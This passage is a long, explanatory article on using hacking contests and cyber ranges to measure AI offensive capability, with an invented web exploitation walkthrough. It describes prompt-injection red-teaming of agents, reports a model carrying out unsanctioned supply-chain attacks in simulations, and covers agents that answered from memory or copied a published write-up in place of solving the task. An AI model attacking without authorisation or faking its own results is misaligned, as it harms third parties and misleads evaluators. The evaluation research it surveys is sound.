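# Public hacking contests as a way to track dangerous AI skills

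## Capture-the-flag contests and the case for using them to track AI

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a computer-security competition in which teams hunt for secret strings, called flags, that the organisers hid in deliberately vulnerable programs or systems. The format developed in the 1990s around DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States, and universities, companies and volunteer clubs now hold CTFs for teaching, recruitment and sport. Since 2025, AI systems have entered them in growing numbers. Some researchers propose treating the results as a cheap public record of how well AI can hack, and so of how dangerous it is becoming. A CTF used this way is an example of a capability competition, a public contest whose results people use as evidence of what AI systems can do.

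### How a contest works

A flag is usually a short phrase inside a fixed wrapper, such as flag{example}. A team that finds one pastes it into the contest's scoring site, which awards points if it matches the stored answer, so nobody has to judge how the team found it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) write that CTFs have become a testbed for AI because they offer this objective test of success and a controlled setting.

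Most challenges belong to one of five types. In cryptography, the team attacks a cipher that has been badly designed or badly used. In reverse engineering, the team works out what a program does without seeing its source code. In web challenges, the team exploits flaws in a site, such as a form that passes a visitor's text straight to the database. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the team takes control of a program by sending input that exploits a mistake in how it handles memory. In forensics, the team recovers hidden data from damaged files, memory dumps or recorded network traffic. Organisers label the remaining challenges "miscellaneous".

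The challenges vary greatly in difficulty. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from CSAW, a student-run contest at New York University. A forensics challenge worth 50 points consists of a file of seemingly random numbers that is really a QR code. A cryptography challenge worth 500 points asks for an administrator's secret code, which is the sum of three other users' codes, but gives the team only the encrypted versions.

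An invented web challenge of the easiest kind, "Night Porter", shows the steps. In the description, a hotel's night porter guards room 0, and players must find out who is staying there. The team receives the address of a running website and a copy of its source code, in which the organisers have replaced the flag with a dummy. Reading the code, a player notices that a developer left a test account in a settings file, with "guest" as both name and password. The account works on the live site and opens a page with the guest's own booking, at an address that ends in "booking=17". The player returns to the code and finds that the lines that fetch a booking check that the visitor has logged in, but not that the booking belongs to that visitor. The player changes 17 to 0 in the address bar, and the site returns the record for room 0, where the guest's name is flag{the_porter_never_asked}.

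Two ordinary mistakes, a leaked password and a missing permission check, are enough to allow a break-in. Because the flag in the code is a dummy, the player has to make the attack work against the live server, which holds the only real flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar real challenge, in which the source code of a login page reveals the username and password and a programming error lets the player skip the one-time code.

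"Night Porter" would appear in a jeopardy-format contest, where every team works on the same list of separate challenges and the targets don't change. In the attack-defence format, each team runs its own copy of a set of vulnerable services. Teams steal flags from each other's copies and repair their own, and they lose points if their repairs stop a service from working for ordinary users.

The difference is large for AI agents, which are language models running in software that lets them issue commands and read the results. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes CyberArena, an attack-defence contest that researchers from UC Berkeley and other institutions built for agents. Twelve agents played 466 matches of three 20-minute rounds. When the researchers ran the same 40 challenges with nobody defending, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and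 GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30. Against live opponents that were patching their systems, their capture rates on those 30 challenges were down to 52%, 37% and 35% respectively by the third round. An attack-defence score measures an agent relative to its opponents, much as a chess rating does, and is harder to max out than a jeopardy score because the opponents improve as well.

Jeopardy organisers can fix the points for each challenge in advance or use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. Suppose every challenge starts at 500 points and drops by 4 for each team that solves it, down to a floor of 100. A challenge that five teams solve is then worth 480 points to each of them, and one that a hundred teams solve is worth 100. Dynamic scoring means the organisers don't have to guess difficulty beforehand, but it also makes a team's total depend on who else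 enters. If forty AI agents enter and all solve the same easy challenge, its value falls by up to 160 points for everybody, even though the human players are no less skilled. The list of solved challenges is therefore more useful than the points for tracking AI.

### Old challenges as benchmarks

Researchers mostly test AI hacking with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks reused on one model after another. Old CTF challenges suit this well because each comes with an answer that a program can check. *InterCode* (2023) includes 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for school students. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. Shao and colleagues started from 568 CSAW challenges and kept 200 after checking by hand that they could still be set up and solved. This check matters because the software may be ten years out of date. Zhang and colleagues took 40 harder tasks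 from four contests held between 2022 and 2024 and recorded how long the fastest human team had needed for each, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. When they tested eight models in 2024, no agent working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

AI models have long since passed that ceiling. Anthropic reports a perfect score on Cybench for its Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, which hugobowne summarises. It considers the benchmark saturated, because models now solve nearly every task and the test is no longer useful for comparing them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field and reports that several testing companies are building more realistic replacements.

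Static benchmarks become less useful over time through contamination as well as saturation. After a contest, players publish write-ups explaining how they solved each challenge, and these can end up in the training data of later models along with the challenges themselves. Developers and governments can slow this down by keeping their test suites private, but then outsiders cannot run the tests for themselves, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the CTF suites of OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Live contests provide new tasks, but they make models harder to compare than static benchmarks do, where every model faces identical tasks.

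### Four kinds of event

The phrase "AI hacking contest" covers four kinds of event: contests between machines only, human contests with an AI entrant, contests with a separate AI track, and contests in which people attack an AI model.

The machine-only contest came to prominence in August 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven automated systems played for more than eight hours without human help, finding and patching flaws in software written for the contest while attacking one another. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the contest and $2 million, according to DARPA (2016). The systems relied on program-analysis tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. Recent machine-only contests use language models instead, among them CyberArena and Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF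 × AgentXploit* (2026), for which entrants built agents to find and exploit publicly disclosed flaws on their own.

DEF CON's organisers invited Mayhem to play in their own contest for human teams, which began the day after the final. Mayhem was the contest's first fully automated entrant. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that any finish except last place would be shocking. The final scores from the organisers, LegitBS (2016), put Mayhem fifteenth of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winning team's 113,555. But it finished only 1,321 points behind the team in fourteenth place and had overtaken human teams many times during the game.

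Language models brought this kind of event back. During 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions, most of them designed for humans. Its results ranged from the top 3% of a school-level contest to no solved challenges in two elite ones. Two of the seven were rounds of a collegiate defence competition, which is not a CTF in the ordinary sense because teams protect a network against human attackers supplied by the organisers.

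In a contest with an AI track, the organisers register or rank AI teams separately, but all teams work on the same challenges. CSAW has run a competition for language-model entrants since 2023. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules, which distinguish entries where a human steers the model, entries where an agent works alone, and hybrids. A flag counts only if the team also submits logs showing how it was found. Without the logs, a correct flag could reflect the model's skill or the human's. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, hosted two AI tracks in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training. In November 2025, Hack The Box ran the NeuroGrid CTF, which gave human-only and AI-augmented teams the same challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec,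 2026) reports that 54 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event held 93 designated agent accounts, of which 46 were active.

By 2026 some organisers were separating AI from humans for the opposite reason, to keep a contest that people could still enjoy and win. *UMassCTF 2026* (UMass CTF, 2026) announced a Regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one with identical challenges, after the organisers rejected monitoring software as too invasive. The Canadian contest HFCTF kept separate AI and No-AI scoreboards, as its team lead dax (2026) recounts in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*. DEF CON's 2026 qualifier barred teams that were fully or mainly autonomous. Separate divisions are useful to people tracking AI because they provide a comparison group of humans playing without AI help, which is getting scarce, but a ban removes the autonomous entrants they most want to see.

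Contests in which people attack an AI model measure how well the model resists attack rather than how well it can hack, although they also have prizes, leaderboards and hackers. The best known is the Arena, run by Gray Swan, an AI security company that works for several large developers. By Gray Swan's count, its first competition, in September and October 2024, drew 631 participants who made about 100,000 attempts to get 25 models to produce harmful output. The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge, which Kahn (2026) describes in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Contestants try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across during a task, such as a web page or a forum post.

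A success in the Arena shows that a model's safeguards failed. It doesn't show whether the model can find a flaw in a server, and a model that is very good at hacking may still be easy to trick. The public Arena also uses only versions of models with their guardrails on, which would be the wrong choice for measuring the most a model can do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's centre for AI standards, likewise presents these events as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. The results don't measure a model's skill, but they are useful because weak safeguards make it easier for criminals to use whatever skill the model has.

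### The argument for tracking

Palisade Research makes the main case in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), which proposes that governments and AI developers fund modest prizes for AI tracks at existing contests and use the results to keep up with what AI can do. Anthropic makes a related case as an entrant, listing the advantages of competitions for testing a model. Neither presents a formal argument, but their combined reasoning can be stated as seven premises.

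1. Solving challenges indicates dangerous skill. Petrov and Volkov want to know whether a model could do substantial damage in the hands of a motivated attacker, and they treat the CTF as a classic test of the skills involved. Anthropic adds that contests lasting several days force a model to keep working past the limits of its memory, and that defence contests pit it against people who adapt. Zhang and colleagues are more guarded. A typical challenge tests one skill in isolation while a real intrusion may chain several flaws together, so they vouch only for carefully chosen challenges as proxies for real hacking.

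2. Fresh challenges avoid contamination. The organisers write new challenges for the event, and Anthropic concludes that the model cannot have seen the answers in training.

3. Open entry draws out more ability than one evaluator can. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and much of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A poor harness makes a strong model look weak. Petrov and Volkov point to the CTF tasks in *InterCode*, where the reported success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o stood at 40% at most until another team raised it to 92% in five weeks. Many teams competing for a prize should stumble on such improvements sooner than one team working alone.

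4. Human rivals give a readable scale. An official who has no idea what 20 solved challenges out of 62 amounts to can understand "better than 90% of the human teams", which is how Petrov and Volkov report that very result. Anthropic also values the range of opponents, from school pupils to professional security researchers.

5. Repeated events give a trend. Petrov and Volkov count hundreds of CTFs a year, each of which could supply another data point. They expect that AI tracks, once popular, would need little or no continuing subsidy.

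6. Entrants have reason to show full ability. Money and a public ranking reward the best performance a team can get, and Petrov and Volkov were surprised by how much they got for a prize pool of $7,500. Anthropic stresses the clock instead: a few days are too short to improve the model itself, so the contest gives an honest snapshot and pushes the staff to get the most out of what they have.

7. Openness does more good than harm. Public results let officials, developers and outside researchers look at the same evidence. Petrov and Volkov released their event data and list the benefits to policy agencies, AI developers and contest organisers. They do not set these against the costs, such as the chance that a public ranking of hacking agents is also useful to attackers. Researchers call that sort of risk an information hazard, one that arises from spreading true information.

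The effect of a false premise depends on which one it is. Contaminated challenges make AI look more capable than it is. Bad harnesses and entrants who hold back make it look less capable, which is the worse error for anyone who wants early warning. If the human teams are a poor yardstick, or the contests change too much from year to year, the captured flags are still real but hard to interpret. The link between flags and dangerous skill matters most, because without it even a well-funded, competitive contest with new challenges could measure little beyond the ability to win contests. The openness premise concerns whether to hold the contests and publish the results at all, and someone could accept the other six premises and still object.

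## What a captured flag shows about dangerous skill

A test has construct validity when it measures what people use it to measure. A driver's theory exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the road signs, but not of whether they can reverse into a parking space. Whether CTFs have construct validity therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from them. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, call CTF performance only a proxy for wider security skill, because the challenges leave out stealth, keeping a foothold over time, moving from machine to machine and dealing with defenders. The case for tracking AI through contests requires flags to indicate dangerous skill in particular, not just security skill in general.

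### What "dangerous" could mean

A model's capability is what it can do when somebody asks it to and sets it up properly. Its willingness is whether it would attack unprompted or refuse a request to attack. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model's help. Real-world risk is the harm to expect, which depends on all of these as well as how many attackers there are, what an attack costs them and how well their targets defend themselves.

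When an agent captures a flag on its own, that is evidence of its capability but almost no evidence of its willingness to attack without permission, because the organisers have invited everyone to attack. Willingness therefore has to be tested separately. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Refusals are also hard to predict. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which one model declined a task because it had no login details, while a sibling model tuned for security work carried it out.

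Researchers measure uplift with randomised trials, which are slow and hard to run well. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists difficulties that 16 practitioners described in interviews. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three chains of hacking tasks, each covering a whole attack, and let half of them use models of the time such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

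RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, using simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. It solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours the human participants had been given, and the whole set cost less than $20. One model saved time by building on another model's earlier work on the same target, so a clean start might have taken longer. The two studies differ in the age of the models and how people used them, and we can't tell from them which mattered more. But anyone who had taken the trial's weak uplift as a measure of AI's hacking ability would have been badly wrong within months.

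A contest score is an even weaker guide to real-world risk. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

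Easy challenges can also be informative about danger, though people usually assume that only the hardest ones are. When models from four large developers got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most of them used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. The beginner's challenge "Night Porter", with its leaked guest password, is a fair picture of how those break-ins happened.

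### Why a solve is stronger evidence than a failure

If an agent solves a challenge by itself, at least one combination of model, harness and budget can do that task, and no later failure changes this. The solve is a lower bound on the model's ability. A failure shows only that one combination didn't solve the challenge on that attempt. To show that a model can't do a task, a tester would have to rule out every other combination, which is impossible in practice.

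A capable model can fail for many reasons. One is a poor harness, the software that supports the model. Booz Allen gave its 18 models no such software, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13 points to the leader's 80. With a harness built for attacks, it rivalled the leader. Another reason is a cap on how much text the model can process. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under such a cap, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted it. Refusals also slow people down, and half of the people with AI access in RAND's trial met them.

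An agent can also get stuck before it reaches the part being tested. AISI built a simulated network called Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. AISI pointed out that this failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

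Failures are still some evidence that a model lacks a skill, and the evidence is stronger when testers make a better attempt. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a certain kind of attack. If a capable model would succeed only 30% of the time with a weak harness, one failure should lower the official's estimate that the model is capable from 50% to about 41%. If a capable model would succeed 95% of the time when several expert teams were using it to compete for a prize, a failure should lower the estimate to about 5%. The case for contests therefore depends heavily on open entry drawing out what a model can do, because otherwise a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

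The lower bound applies to the whole system that captured the flag, including any human who helped, and it doesn't hold if the agent found the answer online. It also doesn't measure reliability, because a contest usually records one success or none, and a single success could come from a model that would succeed every time or one time in ten. Low reliability may not matter much to an attacker who can retry freely. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Reliability matters more against a company with alarms, where the first failed attempt may end the attack.

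### How a challenge differs from a real intrusion

In a penetration test, or pentest, a client pays professionals to attack its systems and report what they find. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the pentesting company Include Security, compares this work with CTFs. A CTF challenge has one target and an intended route to it, whereas a pentester searches a large system for every flaw. A correct flag shows that the player succeeded, but a pentester has to judge whether an apparent flaw is real, since a page that seems to lack a permission check may be public on purpose. Challenges are small, perhaps 200 lines of encryption code, while a client's system can run to millions of lines, some of which the tester can neither see nor run. The pentester must also write a useful report and stay within the agreed scope, because attacking the wrong system can do serious damage, whereas a CTF player who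 breaks the rules risks disqualification.

Include Security concludes that automating pentests is still much harder than automating CTFs, even though its staff had just watched agents solve nearly everything at the BSidesSF 2026 contest. This is convincing as a claim about the profession but less so as a claim about danger, because in some ways a criminal's job is closer to a CTF than a pentester's is. Criminals don't write reports or respect a scope, they need one way in rather than a list of every flaw, and they can usually tell when they have got in.

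The size of real systems makes flaws harder to find, but people can make the problem smaller. Include Security notes that when AI finds flaws in real software, someone has often first made the task more like a capture-the-flag contest by narrowing the search and supplying examples of past flaws. A skilled attacker can also prepare a task for AI in this way.

Two differences between contests and real attacks matter more for judging danger. First, a CTF player knows that a flaw exists, because the organisers put it there, and can keep looking with confidence. In Booz Allen's test, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine models that faced a real, unknown flaw in a large software library scored zero. The firm's report adds that Anthropic's leading models did spot the flaw, which is hard to reconcile with the zero scores. Booz Allen also sells a product for stopping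 AI attacks. Second, no one defends the target in a jeopardy contest. In CyberArena, leading agents often failed against live opponents on challenges they had solved without opponents.

### Giving credit for part of an attack

A flag records only whether an attempt succeeded. In the "Night Porter" challenge, an agent that finds the guest account and logs in but doesn't try changing the booking number gets no points, the same as an agent that can't open the source code. This is a serious loss of information for early warning, because the first agent is one step from solving the challenge.

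Al-Kaswan and colleagues built a benchmark called DeepRed to recover some of this information. They took ten fairly easy challenges and used published write-ups to split each into checkpoints, such as recovering a password, getting a command line on the target and becoming "root", the user with full control. One language model summarised the log of each attempt, and a second decided which checkpoints the agent had passed. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Pairs of humans averaged 0.78. The best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans, but when one particular model wrote the summaries, the figure was negative whichever model acted as judge, meaning less agreement than chance would produce. The reliability of checkpoint scores therefore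 depends heavily on which model summarises the logs.

In preliminary tests, no agent captured a root flag on any of the ten challenges, so ordinary scoring would have given them all zero. With checkpoints, the ten models in the main test scored between 5% and 35%, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max scoring highest. The agents did best on challenges that followed a common pattern. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to get lost or repeat commands that had already failed.

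These scores don't set an upper bound on what agents can do. DeepRed excluded expensive models and stopped each attempt after 60 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average, so the limit probably cut many of its attempts short. The conclusion that agents remain limited was fair for cheap models on short runs. In the same month, April 2026, AISI reported that a stronger model with a much larger budget had taken over a whole simulated company network.

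Partial credit is also hard to measure fairly because some checkpoints take more work than others. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a test in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models 28.5, and notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that has passed half the checkpoints may therefore be much less than halfway to a break-in. An agent that invents a route the write-up doesn't mention may also get too little credit. Still, contest organisers who already require logs, as CSAW does for AI entrants, could publish checkpoint results with little extra effort.

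### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI uses ranges because even its hardest CTF tasks test skills one at a time. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI says the network has about 20 machines in four sections and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish.

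In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level CTF tasks but completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of its 32 steps. It was the first model to complete the range. Completing a long chain of steps takes more reliability than solving a single challenge. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a rough illustration, since real agents can retry failed steps and the steps vary in difficulty, but it shows why a model that scores high on separate tasks can still have a low rate of complete attacks. The newer version of Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

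Both ranges had planted weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. Its protections include software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, and its builders planted no route in. To succeed, an agent had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research network.

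AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

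Zero Energy answers the objection that the organisers always plant a flaw, but not most of the objection about defenders. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that no security staff or AI system responded to the attacks, that AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and that the network was small and had no real users. AISI had also turned off the models' own safeguards. A mistake in the router's set-up let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they could skip a stage that AISI had meant to test.

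Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to real systems. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a real cloud system to reach other users' data. The attack chained five steps, which AISI compares to the skills its ranges test, and cost less than £150 to find. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Contests on real software

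Contests can also use more realistic tasks. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real projects, such as the network-analysis program Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA originally gave the total as 70, so earlier accounts have lower percentages. In the semifinal a year before, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence of useful skill than finding planted ones.

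DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of one successful submission, according to the slides that programme manager Carney presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Successful submissions included correct verdicts on other people's bug reports, as well as newly found flaws. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,650 for each distinct planted flaw they found, although that includes the cost of patching and of several teams finding the same flaw. They left more than half of their combined $945,000 budget unspent, so they might have been able to find the nine flaws they missed if they had spent more.

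AIxCC was a defence contest, but attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, so it also measures part of offensive skill. To prove that a flaw existed, a system submitted an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. AIxCC didn't require the further and often difficult step of turning a crash into control of a computer, whereas the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge centred on exploiting programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC's code and records, reports that a proof earned at most 2 points and a patch at most 6.

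The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to attacking skill. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws, about 70 points to the winner's 80, but came sixth of seven because it earned only 14 points for patches. Trail of Bits came second overall despite having the fifth-highest score for finding flaws. Anyone using a defensive contest to track offence should use the scores for finding flaws, not the totals.

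Bug bounties provide a check on contest results, using real systems as targets. On HackerOne, companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their systems, and a leaderboard ranks the reporters. In June 2025 XBOW, a start-up that builds an automated hacking system, announced that its system had reached first place on the US leaderboard. The companies had no reason to accept worthless reports. But a high rank reflects the number of accepted reports as well as their difficulty, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many targets the system failed to break. People at XBOW also reviewed the findings before submitting them.

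### How far the results agree

The most useful comparisons come from models tested both ways. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on isolated tasks, multi-stage scenarios and FrontierCyber, a set of 226 tasks against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. The table also includes AISI's results on Zero Energy.

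| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Zero Energy | never solved | solved in all 11 completed runs |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test, but the size of its lead varied. The gap on isolated network attacks was only six points because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum, yet only GPT-6 Astra could break into the hardened network. Scores on isolated evasion tasks barely differed, even though there was still plenty of room to improve. GPT-6 Astra also failed most of FrontierCyber, including every task in the hardest group, so a perfect score on isolated tasks doesn't mean a model can attack any target.

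An earlier pair of models fits the same pattern, though less strikingly. Digital Today reports that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest isolated tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. Each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though the newer version of Mythos Preview later did better. Ten attempts are too few to separate models of similar strength, but the two sets of results don't conflict.

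The order of events also favours the first premise. No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025. The first complete attack on The Last Ones came a year later, and Zero Energy was completed before the end of 2026. Someone who had taken the first expert-level solves as a warning would have had about a year's notice of the first complete simulated attack. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because new models improve at most things at once, so scores on almost any difficult test would have risen over the same period. A better test would compare models of similar general ability, one much better at CTFs, and see which did better on ranges. None of these studies makes that comparison.

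The evidence supports a narrower claim than contest advocates need. Solving hard, unfamiliar challenges shows that a system has some of the skills an attack requires, and systems that solve more of them have also tended to do better on realistic tests. It doesn't show that the system can chain those skills together, find a flaw nobody planted or get past an alert defender. A low score is reassuring only when strong teams had good tools and enough money. Once most entrants solve every challenge, a contest's scores can fail to show an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

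## Contamination and answer lookup

A captured flag is evidence of skill only if the agent didn't remember or look up a published solution. New challenges mostly avoid this problem until someone publishes their solutions.

### Memory, lookup and familiar techniques

A model might capture the flag in "Night Porter", the invented challenge about a hotel website, a year after the contest. It may have succeeded through contamination, meaning that a player's write-up was in its training data and it reproduced the step of changing the booking number to 0, or even the flag itself. It may instead have used answer lookup, searching the web for "Night Porter" during the test and copying the answer. Or it may have had no information about this challenge and tried other booking numbers because developers often forget to check who owns a record. A test of dangerous skill should give credit for this familiarity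 with a technique, because human experts rely on it too and a criminal could use it against a real hotel.

Memory and lookup need different remedies. Blocking web access doesn't stop a model from using a solution it has memorised. CAISI points out that lookup can spoil even a benchmark published after the model's release, which the model can't have memorised. The literature sometimes confuses the two. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 cases from one experiment as "memorization events", although the agents had found the answers online.

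Logs can show where a flag came from. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of six recent models on 240 old challenges. It includes two runs that would have received full marks from a script that only checks flags. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the contest organisers' write-up on GitHub, which contained the flag.

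Only 17 of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered came from memory or lookup. This is a minimum, because a model that remembers the method from a write-up and then carries out the attack leaves a log that looks just like the log of a model that worked the method out. Of all the flags, 73% followed an attack that the agent had visibly carried out, and 11% came from reasoning that human experts confirmed. In another 151 cases, the agent could read the flag without attacking anything, which is a fault in the challenge or its set-up.

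The hardest cases to classify are new challenges that resemble old ones. Suppose next year's contest includes "Night Clerk", in which a hostel's website has the same missing permission check as "Night Porter" and the secret is in bed 0 instead of room 0. Nobody has seen it before, but anyone who has read a write-up of "Night Porter" can solve it in a minute. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets a model score without using the ability that the test claims to measure. By that rule, "Night Clerk" is a fair test of whether a model can exploit a missing permission check, since real websites often have this flaw, but a poor test of whether it can find a kind of flaw it has not seen before.

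Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance some changes that leave the required skill the same, then reporting scores on both the original and the altered tasks. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did this with 16 old, mostly easy challenges written in Python. Across 13 model set-ups, agents solved the originals in 98.0% of attempts. When the researchers renamed every variable and function, the rate was 97.3%. It fell to 64% when they padded the code with useless loops, conditions, functions and comments all at once, and to 28% when they used a separate program to scramble it.

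The models weren't relying on familiar names. But renaming leaves the method unchanged, so a model that remembered the method would also have passed. The later drops in performance aren't evidence of memorisation, because padded or scrambled code is harder for anyone to read. Almost all the failures came from agents running out of their text allowance before they had an answer. A better test would change the challenge so that the old method no longer works. If the hostel used long random codes instead of bed numbers, a model that understood the flaw would look for a page that leaks the codes, while one that knew only the old method would keep trying 0.

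Web searches need a similar distinction, because human players routinely search during contests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) allowed agents to look up general techniques, such as a known attack on the RSA cipher, but counted searching for the name of the contest or challenge as cheating. This rule is workable, but it would not catch an agent that searched for a general description of "Night Clerk" and happened to find a write-up of "Night Porter". Most contests would also allow a human player to do this.

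### The same agents on live and old challenges

The most direct way to test whether fresh challenges matter is to give the same agents both fresh and old ones. Lee, Bae and Yun did this in *CTFusion* (May 2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university.

They first needed a way for several agents to play in a live contest without disturbing it. Each account in a CTF is a team on the public scoreboard, so six agents with six accounts would crowd the ranking and, under dynamic scoring, reduce the value of challenges for the human teams. If the agents shared one account, the first to solve a challenge would mark it as solved for the other five.

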